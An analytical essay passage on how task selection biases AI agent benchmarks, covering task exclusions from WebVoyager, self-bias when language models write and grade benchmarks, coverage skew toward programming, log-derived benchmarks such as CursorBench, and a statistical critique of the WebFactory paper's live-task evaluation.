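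Skyvern, which makes a competing agent, removed only 8 tasks, because their answers were no longer valid. One was to find out when Apple would release its Vision Pro headset, which was already on sale. The company updated old travel dates, published a full list of its changes and the record of every run, and reported a score of 85.85%. But Akkil and colleagues found that it had also changed a request for a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe to a request for one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. They judged that Skyvern had made numerous tasks easier. Akkil and most of the co-authors work at Emergence AI, which makes a rival agent called Agent-E, but anyone can check the changes they describe.

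Other developers shortened the task list differently. Steel.dev's *WebVoyager*, a leaderboard that collects published scores, notes that Kura removed 41 tasks because they were invalid or had login problems. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports testing on 590 tasks and redirecting those that depended on Google to Bing. Google and OpenAI also removed tasks, but Akkil and colleagues could not determine how many. The last column of the table below shows each score with every missing task counted as a failure.

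| Agent | Tasks scored | Reported score | Missing tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfer 2 | 590 | 97.1% | 89.1% |
| Browser Use | 586 | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Kura | 602 | 87.0% | 81.5% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 85.85% | 84.8% |
| Convergence | 640 | 82% | 81.6% |
| Agent-E | 643 | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Browser Use drops from second place to fifth, and Skyvern moves up from fourth to second. The last column is a worst case, and it is unfair to developers who removed tasks that really were impossible. But the exclusions are large enough to decide the order of agents in the middle of the table. Skyvern's published runs and Browser Use's published list of removed tasks would allow a fairer comparison on the tasks that both companies kept and neither edited.

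Scoring one agent on both versions of a list would isolate the effect of the exclusions. Suppose an agent completes 400 of the 643 tasks, or 62.2%. If its developer drops 55 tasks, of which the agent had completed 10, the score rises to 390 out of 588, or 66.3%. If the agent had completed 34 of the 55, about its overall rate, the score would stay at 62.2%.

Besides exclusions, the published scores differ in how developers reviewed results and counted blocked websites. Browser Use's staff reviewed only the results that their automatic grader had marked "failed" or "unknown", as Zunic says openly. This is the same one-sided review as in the earlier example, and Akkil and colleagues criticize it for that reason. Agent-E's score counts CAPTCHAs and server outages as failures, while most other developers do not say how they counted them.

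The comparison in *WEBSIGHT* (Bhathal and Gupta, 2025) is weaker still. Their agent scored 68% on 50 tasks, which they describe as a filtered subset from Skyvern. Skyvern's page describes removing 8 tasks, which leaves 635, and doesn't mention a set of 50. Bhathal and Gupta list their result in a table with scores from the full list and other filtered versions, and conclude that their agent beats Runner H, which scored 67%. With one fewer success, their agent would have scored 66%, below Runner H.

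Bhathal and Gupta also report that the agent was right 97.14% of the time "among tasks completed". That figure is 34 out of 35, because it excludes the 15 tasks on which the agent hit the ten-minute time limit. Across all 50 tasks, the agent succeeded on 34, or 68%. The higher figure measures how often the agent is right when it finishes, but it overstates how often a user would get the job done by 29 percentage points.

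Akkil and colleagues propose that when a task becomes impossible, the benchmark should formally remove it and recalculate every earlier score. They also built a revised benchmark of 535 tasks, on which OpenAI's Operator agent scored 68.6%, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported on WebVoyager. Exclusions cannot account for the whole gap, because the revised benchmark replaces some easy tasks with harder ones and fails an agent that finds the answer on the wrong website.

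### How far a free choice of tests can go

The clearest demonstrations of what selective testing can do come from forecasting and time-series classification, not from agents. In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) set out to make a bad idea look good. The archive is a collection of datasets for testing programs that classify sequences of measurements, such as heartbeats. The standard baseline gives each new sequence the label of its nearest match. Dau and colleagues removed the first quarter of every sequence, applied the same method to the rest, and wrote a mock report on 20 selected datasets, in which their method beat the baseline every time.

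Across all 85 datasets then in the archive, the method won on 19 and lost or drew on 66, with a win defined as an improvement of at least one percentage point. On one set of medical images, accuracy fell by 23 points. Every number in the mock report was true. Dau and colleagues do not accuse anyone of choosing datasets this way, but they point out that an outsider cannot tell whether a researcher picked a subset before or after seeing the results. For several years, researchers who wanted access to the archive had to promise informally to test on every dataset, but some still tested on only a few.

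In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 forecasting models on a varied collection of datasets, then looked for the subsets on which each model ranked highest. By choosing four datasets, a typical number in published studies, a researcher could report 46% of the models as the best and 77% as among the top three. With three datasets, the figures rose to 54% and 92%. With six, 77% could still be reported as among the top three. These figures show what is possible through selective reporting and don't estimate how often researchers have done it.

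Developers who drop a few tasks from WebVoyager have much less freedom than developers who report on 50 tasks of their own choosing. Removing 55 of 643 tasks can raise a score by a factor of at most 643/588, which would turn 80% into 87.5%. That is enough to pass a close rival, but not enough to make one of the worst agents appear to be the best.

An evaluator can also change a ranking without leaving out any data. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared methods for predicting monthly sales on a marketplace for technical repair work. The company's own method takes sales from the same month of the previous year and adjusts them for recent growth. It ranked 2nd of 19 at predicting the market total, but 23rd of 25 at predicting sales to individual customers. When both comparisons used the same 19 methods and test dates, it fell from 2nd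 to 17th. The market total is easy to predict because the ups and downs of thousands of customers largely cancel out. This example changes what the evaluator scores, not which tasks the evaluator selects, so it is only indirect evidence about selection bias.

Islam and Mohammed did have to leave some customers out, because the company's system makes no forecast for a customer with less than 13 months of history. Only 1,887 of the 5,779 customers qualified for the test. They publish both numbers because, they argue, a leaderboard that quietly dropped the excluded customers would describe "a smaller and easier business than the real one".

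## Who writes the tasks: language models, developers and users

Before any filters or exclusions are applied, the author of the tasks has already made a selection by deciding which ones to write, and there is no record of what was left out. Some benchmark builders now have a language model write the tasks, which costs less than paying people and can produce tasks on any subject. If they then test the same model on those tasks, it tends to score better than it should, an effect researchers call self-bias.

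### Tasks written by a language model

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, define self-bias by comparison with a human-written benchmark. Some benchmarks are harder than others, so they first divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. Then

self-bias = relative score on the model's own benchmark − relative score on the human-written benchmark

Suppose a model answers 66% of the questions it wrote correctly, while the reference models average 60%. Its relative score is 1.10. If it matches the average on the human-written questions, its relative score there is 1.00 and its self-bias is 0.10, which corresponds to 6 percentage points on its own benchmark.

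In one study, seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a math benchmark and a language-understanding benchmark, and all seven then took every benchmark. Self-bias, a model's advantage on the benchmark it wrote, averaged 0.103 in math and 0.058 in language understanding. The human-written benchmarks used for comparison were an imperfect standard because some models had apparently seen their questions in training. This makes self-bias look too small for those models and too large for the others.

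To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues had the model supply one part of the benchmark at a time. To test the choice of questions, they used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of people to reword the model's questions and supply the answers.

| What the tested model supplied | Math | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The whole benchmark | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Only the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
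| Only the answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The separate effects overlap, so they add up to more than the total. The answer key has by far the largest effect. A model that puts a wrong answer in the key is likely to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and it is then marked correct. This is a grading error that favors the model that wrote the key. Only the choice of questions is selection bias in the strict sense, and its effect is about a quarter of the total in math and about an eighth in language understanding. A builder who lets a model propose tasks but has people write and test the grader should therefore avoid most of the problem.

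Yuan and colleagues propose correcting self-bias by having several models write the benchmark together. The models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and revise their answer keys after seeing how the others answered. The final benchmark includes questions from every model, with more from those whose questions give results close to those of the whole mixture. In math, pooling, rewording and revising reduced self-bias only from 0.12 to 0.10. Mixing the questions in equal parts lowered it to 0.02, and weighting the mixture lowered it to 0.014. Across all tasks and methods, the average correlation with scores on human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833, while token use increased by about 30%.

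Most of that gain came from dilution, because the errors no longer all favored the same model. In math, the share of answer keys that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so more than one key in ten was still wrong.

### Bias in writing and bias in grading

Many tasks have no answer key, so a model may grade the results as well as write the tasks. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used translation to study the two roles separately, testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. To isolate the effect of writing, they had one model write 200 texts for each language pair, had all three translate them, and graded the translations with an independent scoring program. To isolate the effect of grading, they had one of the three models grade translations of texts written by people.

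The self-bias measure uses ranks from 1 (best) to 3. It takes a model's rank when that model does the writing or grading and subtracts its average rank when its two rivals do. A negative number means the model favors itself.

| Model's role | Language of the texts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Low-resource | −0.17 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Writing | English | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
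| Grading | Low-resource | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Grading | English | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In the low-resource languages, such as Bemba and Aymara, which have little text for models to learn from, every model's grading produced more bias than its task writing. When one model did both, the bias was larger than from writing alone. Each of the three models ranked itself first, so at most one of those rankings can be right.

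Xu and colleagues trace the writing bias to a lack of variety. In a language it handles poorly, a model relies on a few patterns of its own, which it then translates better than other models do. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's contained heavy repetition. Keeping only the 50 most varied texts of each 200 reduced the bias slightly compared with keeping 50 random ones. Gemini's writing bias went from −0.21 to −0.17, GPT-4.1's from −0.24 to −0.20, and Claude's from −0.05 to slightly above zero.

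They also found an effect that resembles a solvability filter. When the models had to write each text together with a reference translation, they produced texts they could translate better. Gemini's average error score in Bemba fell from 8.5 to 2.7. No one discarded any texts, but the model seems to have avoided sentences it could not handle. A model that writes an agent task together with its solution might do the same.

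Neither study tested agents. Most agent benchmarks are in English, where the writing bias was small, but a benchmark in English can still be biased. When one model both wrote open-ended chat prompts in English and graded the answers, the bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude but about −0.2 for GPT-4.1. The simplest precaution is to have models outside the comparison do the writing and grading. Xu and colleagues found that their three models mostly agreed on how to rank three weaker open models, although GPT-4.1 favored one, Qwen3-32B.

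### What developers find easy to check

Developers who write tasks by hand are not being tested themselves, but they still choose what the tasks cover. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared those choices with the US labor market. They arranged O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and their activities, into two trees. One divides work into 23 job families, then occupations, then specific duties. The other divides work into skills, with 41 activities at the finest level.

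GPT-5 then read each benchmark task and marked every branch the task involved. The 43 benchmarks contained 72,342 tasks, many of them nearly alike. To save money, the researchers sampled tasks in batches of five until further batches added few new branches, which left 10,288 tasks.

The results lean heavily toward programming. The "computer and mathematical" job family employs 7.6% of US workers but has 8,622 benchmark examples in the study's chart, as The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports. That is 45% of the 19,179 examples in the analysis, a total that exceeds the sample because one task can belong to several families. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital.

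The benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation is weighted by how much the skill matters in it. Few of their tasks involve dealing with other people. A benchmark with more tasks does not necessarily cover more kinds of work. WebShop's 12,251 shopping tasks cover 8.7% of the job categories, while the 220 public tasks of OpenAI's GDPval cover 47.8%.

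Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience". Programming tasks are easy to state, and a computer can check the result by running tests. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the distribution and did not ask the benchmark builders. Developers may also build benchmarks for the people who already use agents. The Decoder also cites an analysis by Anthropic in which software development made up nearly half of agents' tool calls through the company's public interface, about the same as its share of the benchmark examples. The two explanations can reinforce each other, since developers improve agents on tasks they can measure, and people then use agents for the tasks they do well.

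The mapping is reliable enough for the main finding but less so for the small categories. The main text reports about 90% agreement between GPT-5 and human annotators on 90 examples. The appendix describes a different check, which used 20 examples from every benchmark and found 92% to 93% agreement. At either error rate, mistakes could easily change the count for a category as small as legal work. Some tasks also fit more than one category, such as a request to build a music recommendation system, which could count as media or programming. The sampling also shrank the largest benchmarks most, so the percentages do not describe all 72,342 tasks.

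The covariance identity implies that the emphasis on programming biases a score only if agents do better or worse at programming than at other work. Wang and colleagues report that agents perform especially well in software engineering, though their success falls sharply on complex tasks. Someone who averaged these benchmarks to predict performance across all office work would therefore probably overestimate it. The study provides little evidence about whether the imbalance also changes the ranking of agents, because different benchmarks often test different agents.

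### From users' work to gradable tasks

Tasks can instead be based on work that people already do. Someone still has to turn that work into a task with a clear request and a way to grade the result, which usually leaves out part of the original work.

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total, which gave 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the finished product that its writer would deliver. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times. To grade an agent, professionals in the same occupation compare its product with the task writer's without being told which is which.

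Benchmark tasks leave out much of the original job. GDPval excludes work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. It also gives the agent the full context, which an employee would often have to discover. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of providing this context by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context, so at least this simplification raises the score. The experiment does not show whether other models would lose as much.

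Recruiting more experts can add occupations without making the set representative. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces 83 further tasks from the company Snorkel AI, in 36 occupations that GDPval lacks. These tasks take experts a median of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.3 for GDPval, and come with more files. But the number of tasks per occupation does not follow the occupation's share of the economy.

Crowdsourced tasks come from ordinary users instead of experts. For Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, crowd workers proposed the requests and recorded themselves carrying them out. This is cheaper than using experts and covers everyday errands that no professional would submit. But workers paid to invent an errand don't need the result, so they can pick whatever is easy to do on the website and have no reason to return the next day to fix a wrong booking.

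Public issue trackers supply requests from people who wanted the result. SWE-bench runs each project's own tests on the modified code, so the project's developers have in effect written the grader (Xu, Du and colleagues, *Work Agents*, 2026). No one has to invent requests or tests for the benchmark, but only issues that someone fixed and tested can qualify. This excludes requests that the developers rejected or never got around to, as well as the discussion of whether a change was a good idea. The tests can also fit one particular fix too closely, as in the Pylint task.

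Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, used companies' descriptions of their business processes to build 555 tasks in customer relationship management, the software companies use to keep track of customers and orders. Some tasks come from five applications that practitioners and domain experts helped to develop and review. Others come from 22 types of workflow in a public collection of "agent recipes" by Salesforce, where all three researchers work.

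They turned each workflow into a task in four parts:

1. The business records become a database that resets before every attempt.
2. The actions an employee could take become tools that the agent can call.
3. The customer's side of the conversation becomes instructions for a simulated user, which a language model plays.
4. The definition of success becomes a list of checks on the agent's actions, its replies and the final records.

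The researchers included a scenario only if all its goals, rules and effects fit this format, and they confirmed that a reference solution could complete every task. The checks can catch errors that a reading of the conversation would miss, such as an agent charging a customer twice while giving a good reply. The format excludes workflows that depend on a phone call or on a judgment the checks cannot express. For the tasks from recipes, Banerjee and colleagues themselves compared the workflows with the checks; they do not claim that independent experts reviewed all 555 tasks.

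The recipes are also mildly biased toward tasks that agents can solve. They are examples of what developers can build with agents, so someone had already judged each workflow suitable for an agent before the researchers chose any tasks.

Most of these methods also leave out the organization in which the work is done. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who must determine colleagues' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, and some of them conflict. A benchmark would normally put all the facts in the prompt and test only the calculation. Barres and colleagues found that 118 of 522 prominent benchmarks claimed to cover at least one of six features of organizational work, such as scattered information or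 divided authority. Working with colleagues was almost entirely absent.

### Tasks from product logs

Logs avoid some of this tidying because they record requests as users typed them. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, builds its own benchmark, CursorBench, from real sessions by the company's engineers (Jain, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*). A tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that produced it. The company then cleans up these pairs of requests and solutions and deliberately keeps the descriptions short and vague, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026).

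CursorBench tasks look very different from GDPval requests. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one that consists of an error report and the single word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, which tests whether the model will correct them. Cursor built the benchmark after noticing that public scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models. Jain reports that CursorBench distinguishes better between models and agrees more closely with what happens when developers use them.

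The main objection to logs is that they record what people already trust a product to do. A task enters a benchmark like CursorBench only if an engineer thinks it worth asking the agent and the work ends in code that the engineer keeps. The first condition excludes tasks that users have learned not to give the agent. The second acts as a solvability filter based on the product's own agent, but the filter is weaker because an engineer can retry a request or repair the result by hand.

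In the earlier examples, agent A scored 90% on X tasks and 30% on Y tasks, while agent B scored 50% and 70%. Suppose A is built into the product and B is its rival. Users need X and Y equally often, but they have noticed that A is bad at Y.

| Tasks that enter the benchmark | Share that are X | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything users need | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| What they ask A to do, if they ask for Y half as often | 67% | 70% | 57% |
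| Only those requests that A completes in one try | 86% | 81% | 53% |

The agents are equally good for these users, yet A leads by 28 points on a benchmark made entirely of real requests.

Some evidence suggests that logged tasks depend on what agents can do. *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* notes that code changes in CursorBench roughly doubled in size between its first and third versions. Engineers may have handed over bigger jobs as the agents improved, but Cursor may also have picked harder tasks to keep the benchmark useful. A late 2025 study by the University of California, Berkeley, and partners, summarized by The Decoder, found that companies mostly use agents as simple, tightly controlled tools and that reliability is the biggest obstacle to wider use. Logs from those companies would contain few of the long, open-ended tasks that managers do not yet trust agents to do.

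Studies of usage across products show a similar concentration but do not explain it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites research in which programming accounted for 58% of the tokens (the units of text that models process) on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. It also cites earlier research reporting that people use Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. Programming's share may be high because agents are good at it, because programmers adopt new tools early, or because programming uses more tokens per task. To separate these explanations, a study would have to count the tasks that users abandoned or never gave to an agent, which these figures leave out.

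The other half of the objection, that logs favor the product's own agent, has only one rough test. Cursor owns the logs, but its own model scored 63.2% on CursorBench in May 2026, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with 64.8% (Digital Applied, 2026). However, Cursor's users can choose between models from several companies, and the engineers may have used Claude in many of the logged sessions. In that case, the second gate would have favored Claude. A record of which model handled each session would allow a better test. The log would be biased if every model did unusually well on the tasks from its own sessions, even after allowing for their difficulty.

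One response is to use logs to estimate what people want, but take the tasks from elsewhere. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a test of agents that search the web and write reports, collected 96,147 queries to a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out the 44,019 that called for in-depth research and sorted them into 22 topics to estimate the demand for each. This removes the second gate, since a query counts whether or not the chatbot answered it well. The first gate remains, because people who expected a poor answer may not have asked.

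Patwardhan and colleagues avoid both gates by starting from occupations. They call usage data a lagging indicator because people can take years to adopt a technology after it becomes capable. Another option is to ask workers, as in a survey described in *JobBench* (2026) that recorded whether they wanted to delegate individual duties in O\*NET. WebFactory starts from users' goals. None of these approaches needs a record of what an agent has already done, but all of them depend on someone's judgment of which tasks matter, and that judgment may reflect what today's agents can do.

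The seriousness of the objection depends on the target population. Cursor wants to know which model will best serve the engineers who use its editor now, so the tasks they never hand over to an agent matter little. The company could weaken the second gate by keeping requests that ended in failure and using an engineer's later solution as the reference. Someone choosing an agent for a law firm has no similar log of requests, and a high score on CursorBench is weak evidence of how the agent would perform there.

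## The "user-first, model-agnostic" protocol, step by step

A builder who starts from users' goals does not need logs, but still has to turn those goals into a list of tasks. Sicheng Fan and colleagues describe a procedure for this, which they call "User-First, Model-Agnostic", in an appendix to *WebFactory*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

The paper is mainly about training. Language models build ten imitation websites and write tasks for them. A strong agent from OpenAI, computer-use-preview, carries out the tasks, and the records that pass several checks become training data for a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The researchers call the resulting agent WebFactory-3B. To find out whether its skills carried over to real websites, they put together 90 live tasks, 30 each on Amazon, Airbnb and Booking.com, and tested four agents on them. They chose the tasks as follows:

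1. Define the tasks from the steps that users need to take, before evaluating any agent.
2. Divide the tasks by stage. *Discovery* is an ambiguous search that requires exploration, *refinement* is filtering by price, brand or amenities, and *action* changes something, such as the contents of a cart or the dates of a stay.
3. Exclude single-step tasks and keep those with 3 to 5 steps ("medium") or more than 5 ("high").
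4. Use live websites that correspond to imitation websites in the training data.
5. Check by hand that every task is feasible, within 24 hours before the agents run.

### Defining tasks before any agent runs

If Fan and colleagues followed the first step, they didn't choose any task based on whether an agent passed or failed it. That rules out adversarial filtering and agent-based solvability filters.

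But the rule only covers when the tasks were written, and people can favor an agent without running it. The researchers knew what their agent had been trained on. They write that the live tasks test "specific interaction capabilities", and that pop-up windows, calendars and multi-step filters are hard for general models without special training. They may have concluded this only after seeing the results. But if they had it in mind when they wrote the tasks, the benchmark would favor an agent trained on such controls, even though they wrote every task before running any agent.

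It is also unclear where the workflows came from, because the appendix refers to "necessary user workflows" but cites no logs, surveys or interviews. For GDPval, by comparison, professionals wrote tasks from their own jobs. Fan and colleagues probably relied on their own sense of how people shop and book trips. This is less of a problem than it would be for legal work, because most researchers have done these things themselves. But their experience doesn't show how often people in general need each kind of task, so an average over the 90 tasks doesn't estimate how often the agent would succeed for a typical user.

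An outsider cannot confirm from the paper that the tasks were chosen before any agent was tested. The appendix contains nine sample tasks, but not the full list or the date the researchers settled it. A copy of the list dated before the first run would have been enough. The paper gives a GitHub address for its code and resources, but the appendix does not direct readers to a task list there. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user named Fan-Sicheng has been active on the page of webagentlab, a group that works on web agents. In mid-2026 that page had two datasets, both for a project called WebChain, but no list of the live tasks.

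### The three stages and the sample tasks

Fan and colleagues say they "strictly stratified" the tasks by stage, but they do not report how many tasks are in each stage. Their nine samples have different labels. In the table below, the last column applies the paper's stage definitions to each sample.

| Website | Label in the paper | Sample task, shortened | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Precise search | Find a particular model of Sony headphones in black and report the price | None |
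| Amazon | Constraint filtering | Find an ASUS gaming monitor under $300 and add the first result to the cart | Refinement and action |
| Amazon | Cart flow | Add a particular Logitech mouse to the cart and change the quantity to 2 | Action |
| Airbnb | Date and location search | Search for a stay in Kyoto for two adults from September 10 to 15 | Action |
| Airbnb | Amenity filtering | Find a Paris home with wifi, a kitchen and a washing machine | Refinement |
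| Airbnb | Detail extraction | Check whether a cabin at Lake Tahoe allows pets | None |
| Booking.com | Multi-criteria | Search for a New York hotel for a family on a September weekend | Action |
| Booking.com | Sort and select | Open the best-reviewed London hotel under £200 a night | Refinement |
| Booking.com | Room configuration | Select a king room with breakfast at the Hilton Tokyo | Action |

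None of the nine tasks is a discovery task. The closest begins "Search for 'Sony WH-1000XM5 headphones'", which gives the exact model number, and its label is "precise search". An ambiguous query would be something like "find good headphones for a noisy office", where the agent has to work out which features matter and compare products. The other 81 tasks may include discovery tasks, but Fan and colleagues present the nine as representative.

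A shortage of discovery tasks could affect the agents' ranking as well as their scores. In WebMall, giving GPT-5.4 a notepad made it better at finding the cheapest offers but worse at searching from vague descriptions. If the live tasks include few vague searches, they would favor agents with strengths similar to the notepad version's.

The labels suggest that the researchers organized the tasks by interface pattern. For each sample, the paper lists the controls the agent must use, such as a search bar, sidebar filters, a date picker or a dropdown menu. Organizing tasks this way is sensible for finding controls an agent cannot operate, but it can produce requests that few users would make. One Airbnb task tells the agent to open the first listing for a Lake Tahoe cabin and "verify if 'Pets are allowed'" in the house rules. A traveler with a dog would be more likely to filter for cabins that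 accept pets.

The stages also end before the user buys or books anything, for the good practical reason that completing a booking on a live website costs money. Still, the researchers describe the stages as giving "full spectrum coverage", although the definitions leave out payment, cancellations and returns, where an agent's mistake would cost the user most.

### Counting the steps

Excluding single-step tasks narrows the target population to longer errands. That is a legitimate choice, but the reason Fan and colleagues give, "to force long-horizon reasoning", is about what agents find difficult rather than what users need. The exclusion probably lowers every agent's score but doesn't necessarily change the gaps between them.

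The tiers depend on the number of steps in a task, but the paper does not define "step". The headphone task takes about six steps if each of the agent's actions counts as one: click on the search bar, type the name, press Enter, open the product, choose black and report the price. That would put it in the high tier. If only opening a page counts as a step, the task takes two, the search results and the product page, and two-step tasks belong to neither tier. The researchers store a correct path for every task on the imitation websites and could count its steps automatically, but they do not say who counted the steps for the live tasks or how.

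### Matching the websites to the training data

Amazon corresponds to an imitation website called Shopping, Airbnb to Staybnb, and Booking.com to Hotels. Other imitation websites in the training data cover flights, car rental, food delivery, event tickets, job hunting, email and company records, but Fan and colleagues did not test live versions of these.

The matching makes sense for testing whether practice on an imitation shop helps an agent on a real one. But the same design is a poor basis for ranking web agents in general. Tasks on websites with no counterpart in WebFactory-3B's training data could not be included, so the choice of websites is not model-agnostic.

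The training tasks also resemble the live ones. The researchers generated some of them from templates for searching, filtering, sorting and filling a cart, with conditions such as a price of $200 or less. One training task is to add an iPhone with 256GB of storage to the cart. The live tasks involve finding a monitor under $300 and adding a mouse to the cart. If this similarity helps WebFactory-3B more than its rivals, the covariance between inclusion and the gap in success rates is positive, and the model's measured lead is larger than its lead on web tasks in general.

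Testing the agents on a few live websites with no counterpart in the training data, such as a library catalog or a government form, would show how much the matching matters. If the agent's lead were about as large on those sites, that would suggest it had learned to use websites generally.

### The 24-hour check

Products sell out and hotels fill up, so Fan and colleagues checked every task by hand within the 24 hours before testing. Because people did the checking, this step is unlikely to favor one agent over another.

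They do not say what they did with tasks that failed the check. The benchmark has exactly 30 tasks per website, so if any failed, they presumably edited or replaced them rather than dropping them. This would be harmless if they did it before running the first agent. If they tested the agents on different days and repaired tasks in between, they would have written some tasks after they knew the first results, and the agents would not all have faced the same list. The paper gives no dates for the runs.

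The check can't rule out every environmental error, so the researchers overstate its effect when they write that it ensures that reported failures reflect "agent capability rather than environmental errors". A monitor's price can rise above $300 between the check and the run, and a website can show different layouts to different visitors. Websites may also block an automated browser while letting a human checker through. The imitation websites have no CAPTCHAs and begin with the user already logged in, so WebFactory-3B had no practice with these obstacles.

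Fan and colleagues also do not explain who or what graded the attempts on live websites. On the imitation websites, a program can compare an agent's answer with the website's own data, but they had no such access to Amazon's data. Some requests also leave room for disagreement. For example, the Paris task asks the agent to open the highest-rated listing, but several homes may share the top rating.

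Anyone who repeats the test will have to change some of the requests, because the Airbnb and Booking.com samples name dates in September without a year. The same problem led developers to edit WebVoyager in different ways. With a published list and a rule for moving the dates, later teams could at least make the same changes.

### The live results

On all three websites, WebFactory-3B had a higher completion rate than GUI-R1-3B, an agent of similar size that other researchers trained on human-annotated data; GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI; and QwenVL2.5-3B, the model from which WebFactory-3B was trained. Fan and colleagues report no live result for computer-use-preview, the stronger agent that produced their training data.

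| Agent | Amazon | Airbnb | Booking.com | Average | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFactory-3B | 55.7% | 51.2% | 53.3% | 53.4% | 43.2–63.4% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 37.8% | 39.6% | 39.5% | 30.0–49.8% |
| GUI-R1-3B | 38.6% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 37.0% | 27.7–47.3% |
| QwenVL2.5-3B | 22.3% | 18.7% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 13.4–29.9% |

The last column uses the Wilson score interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a success rate. Suppose an agent's true success rate is θ. Its measured rate on n independent tasks, p̂, varies around θ with a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/n). The interval contains every value of θ that lies within z standard errors of p̂, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Because θ also appears in the standard error, finding the two ends means solving a quadratic equation, which gives

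[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± (z/(2n)) × √(4n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For WebFactory-3B, p̂ is 0.534 and n is 90. The interval is centered at 0.533 with a margin of 0.101, so it runs from 43.2% to 63.4%. Fan and colleagues report 43.0% to 63.5%, a trivial difference.

The simpler textbook method puts p̂ in place of θ in the standard error. An agent that fails every task then gets an interval of zero width, as if its true success rate were known to be zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval for small benchmarks partly because it avoids this. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson intervals contained the true rate 96.0% of the time with 80 pass-or-fail items and 94.6% with 100, compared with 90.3% and 91.4% for the common t-interval. The Wilson interval is therefore a good choice for 90 tasks.

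The problem is that Fan and colleagues give intervals only for WebFactory-3B and QwenVL2.5-3B, the weakest of the four agents. They point out that the two intervals do not overlap, which is good evidence that the training helped on these tasks. The size of the improvement is much less certain. They call their figure of 162% "robust and significant", but treating the two results as independent gives a 95% range of about 67% to 311%.

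The intervals for GPT-4o and GUI-R1-3B both overlap with WebFactory-3B's, but overlap does not prove that two agents are equally good. An interval for the difference is a better test. Assuming the results are independent, the 95% interval for WebFactory-3B's 16.4-point lead over GUI-R1-3B is about 2 to 31 points, which is modest evidence that it is better. The interval for its 13.9-point lead over GPT-4o runs from just below zero to about 28 points, so that lead falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

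All of these intervals are calculated as if the tasks were independent draws from a larger population, which is doubtful here. An agent that cannot operate Airbnb's calendar will fail every task that needs it, so 30 Airbnb tasks may provide less information than 30 unrelated ones. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows. The intervals also don't account for bias in how the researchers chose the tasks.

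### What a paired test would need

Both agents attempted the same 90 tasks, so a paired test would compare them using only the tasks that one passed and the other failed. If the agents are equally good, each of those tasks is equally likely to have been passed by either one.

The averages do not determine the result of such a test. Rounded to whole tasks, WebFactory-3B completed 48 and GPT-4o completed 36. WebFactory-3B might have passed 14 tasks that GPT-4o failed, while GPT-4o passed 2 that WebFactory-3B failed. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the time, so it would be strong evidence of a difference. But the split might instead be 30 to 18, which gives the same lead of 12 tasks. Equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, too often for it to be strong evidence. Fan and colleagues publish no per-task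 results, so readers cannot tell which split is closer to the truth.

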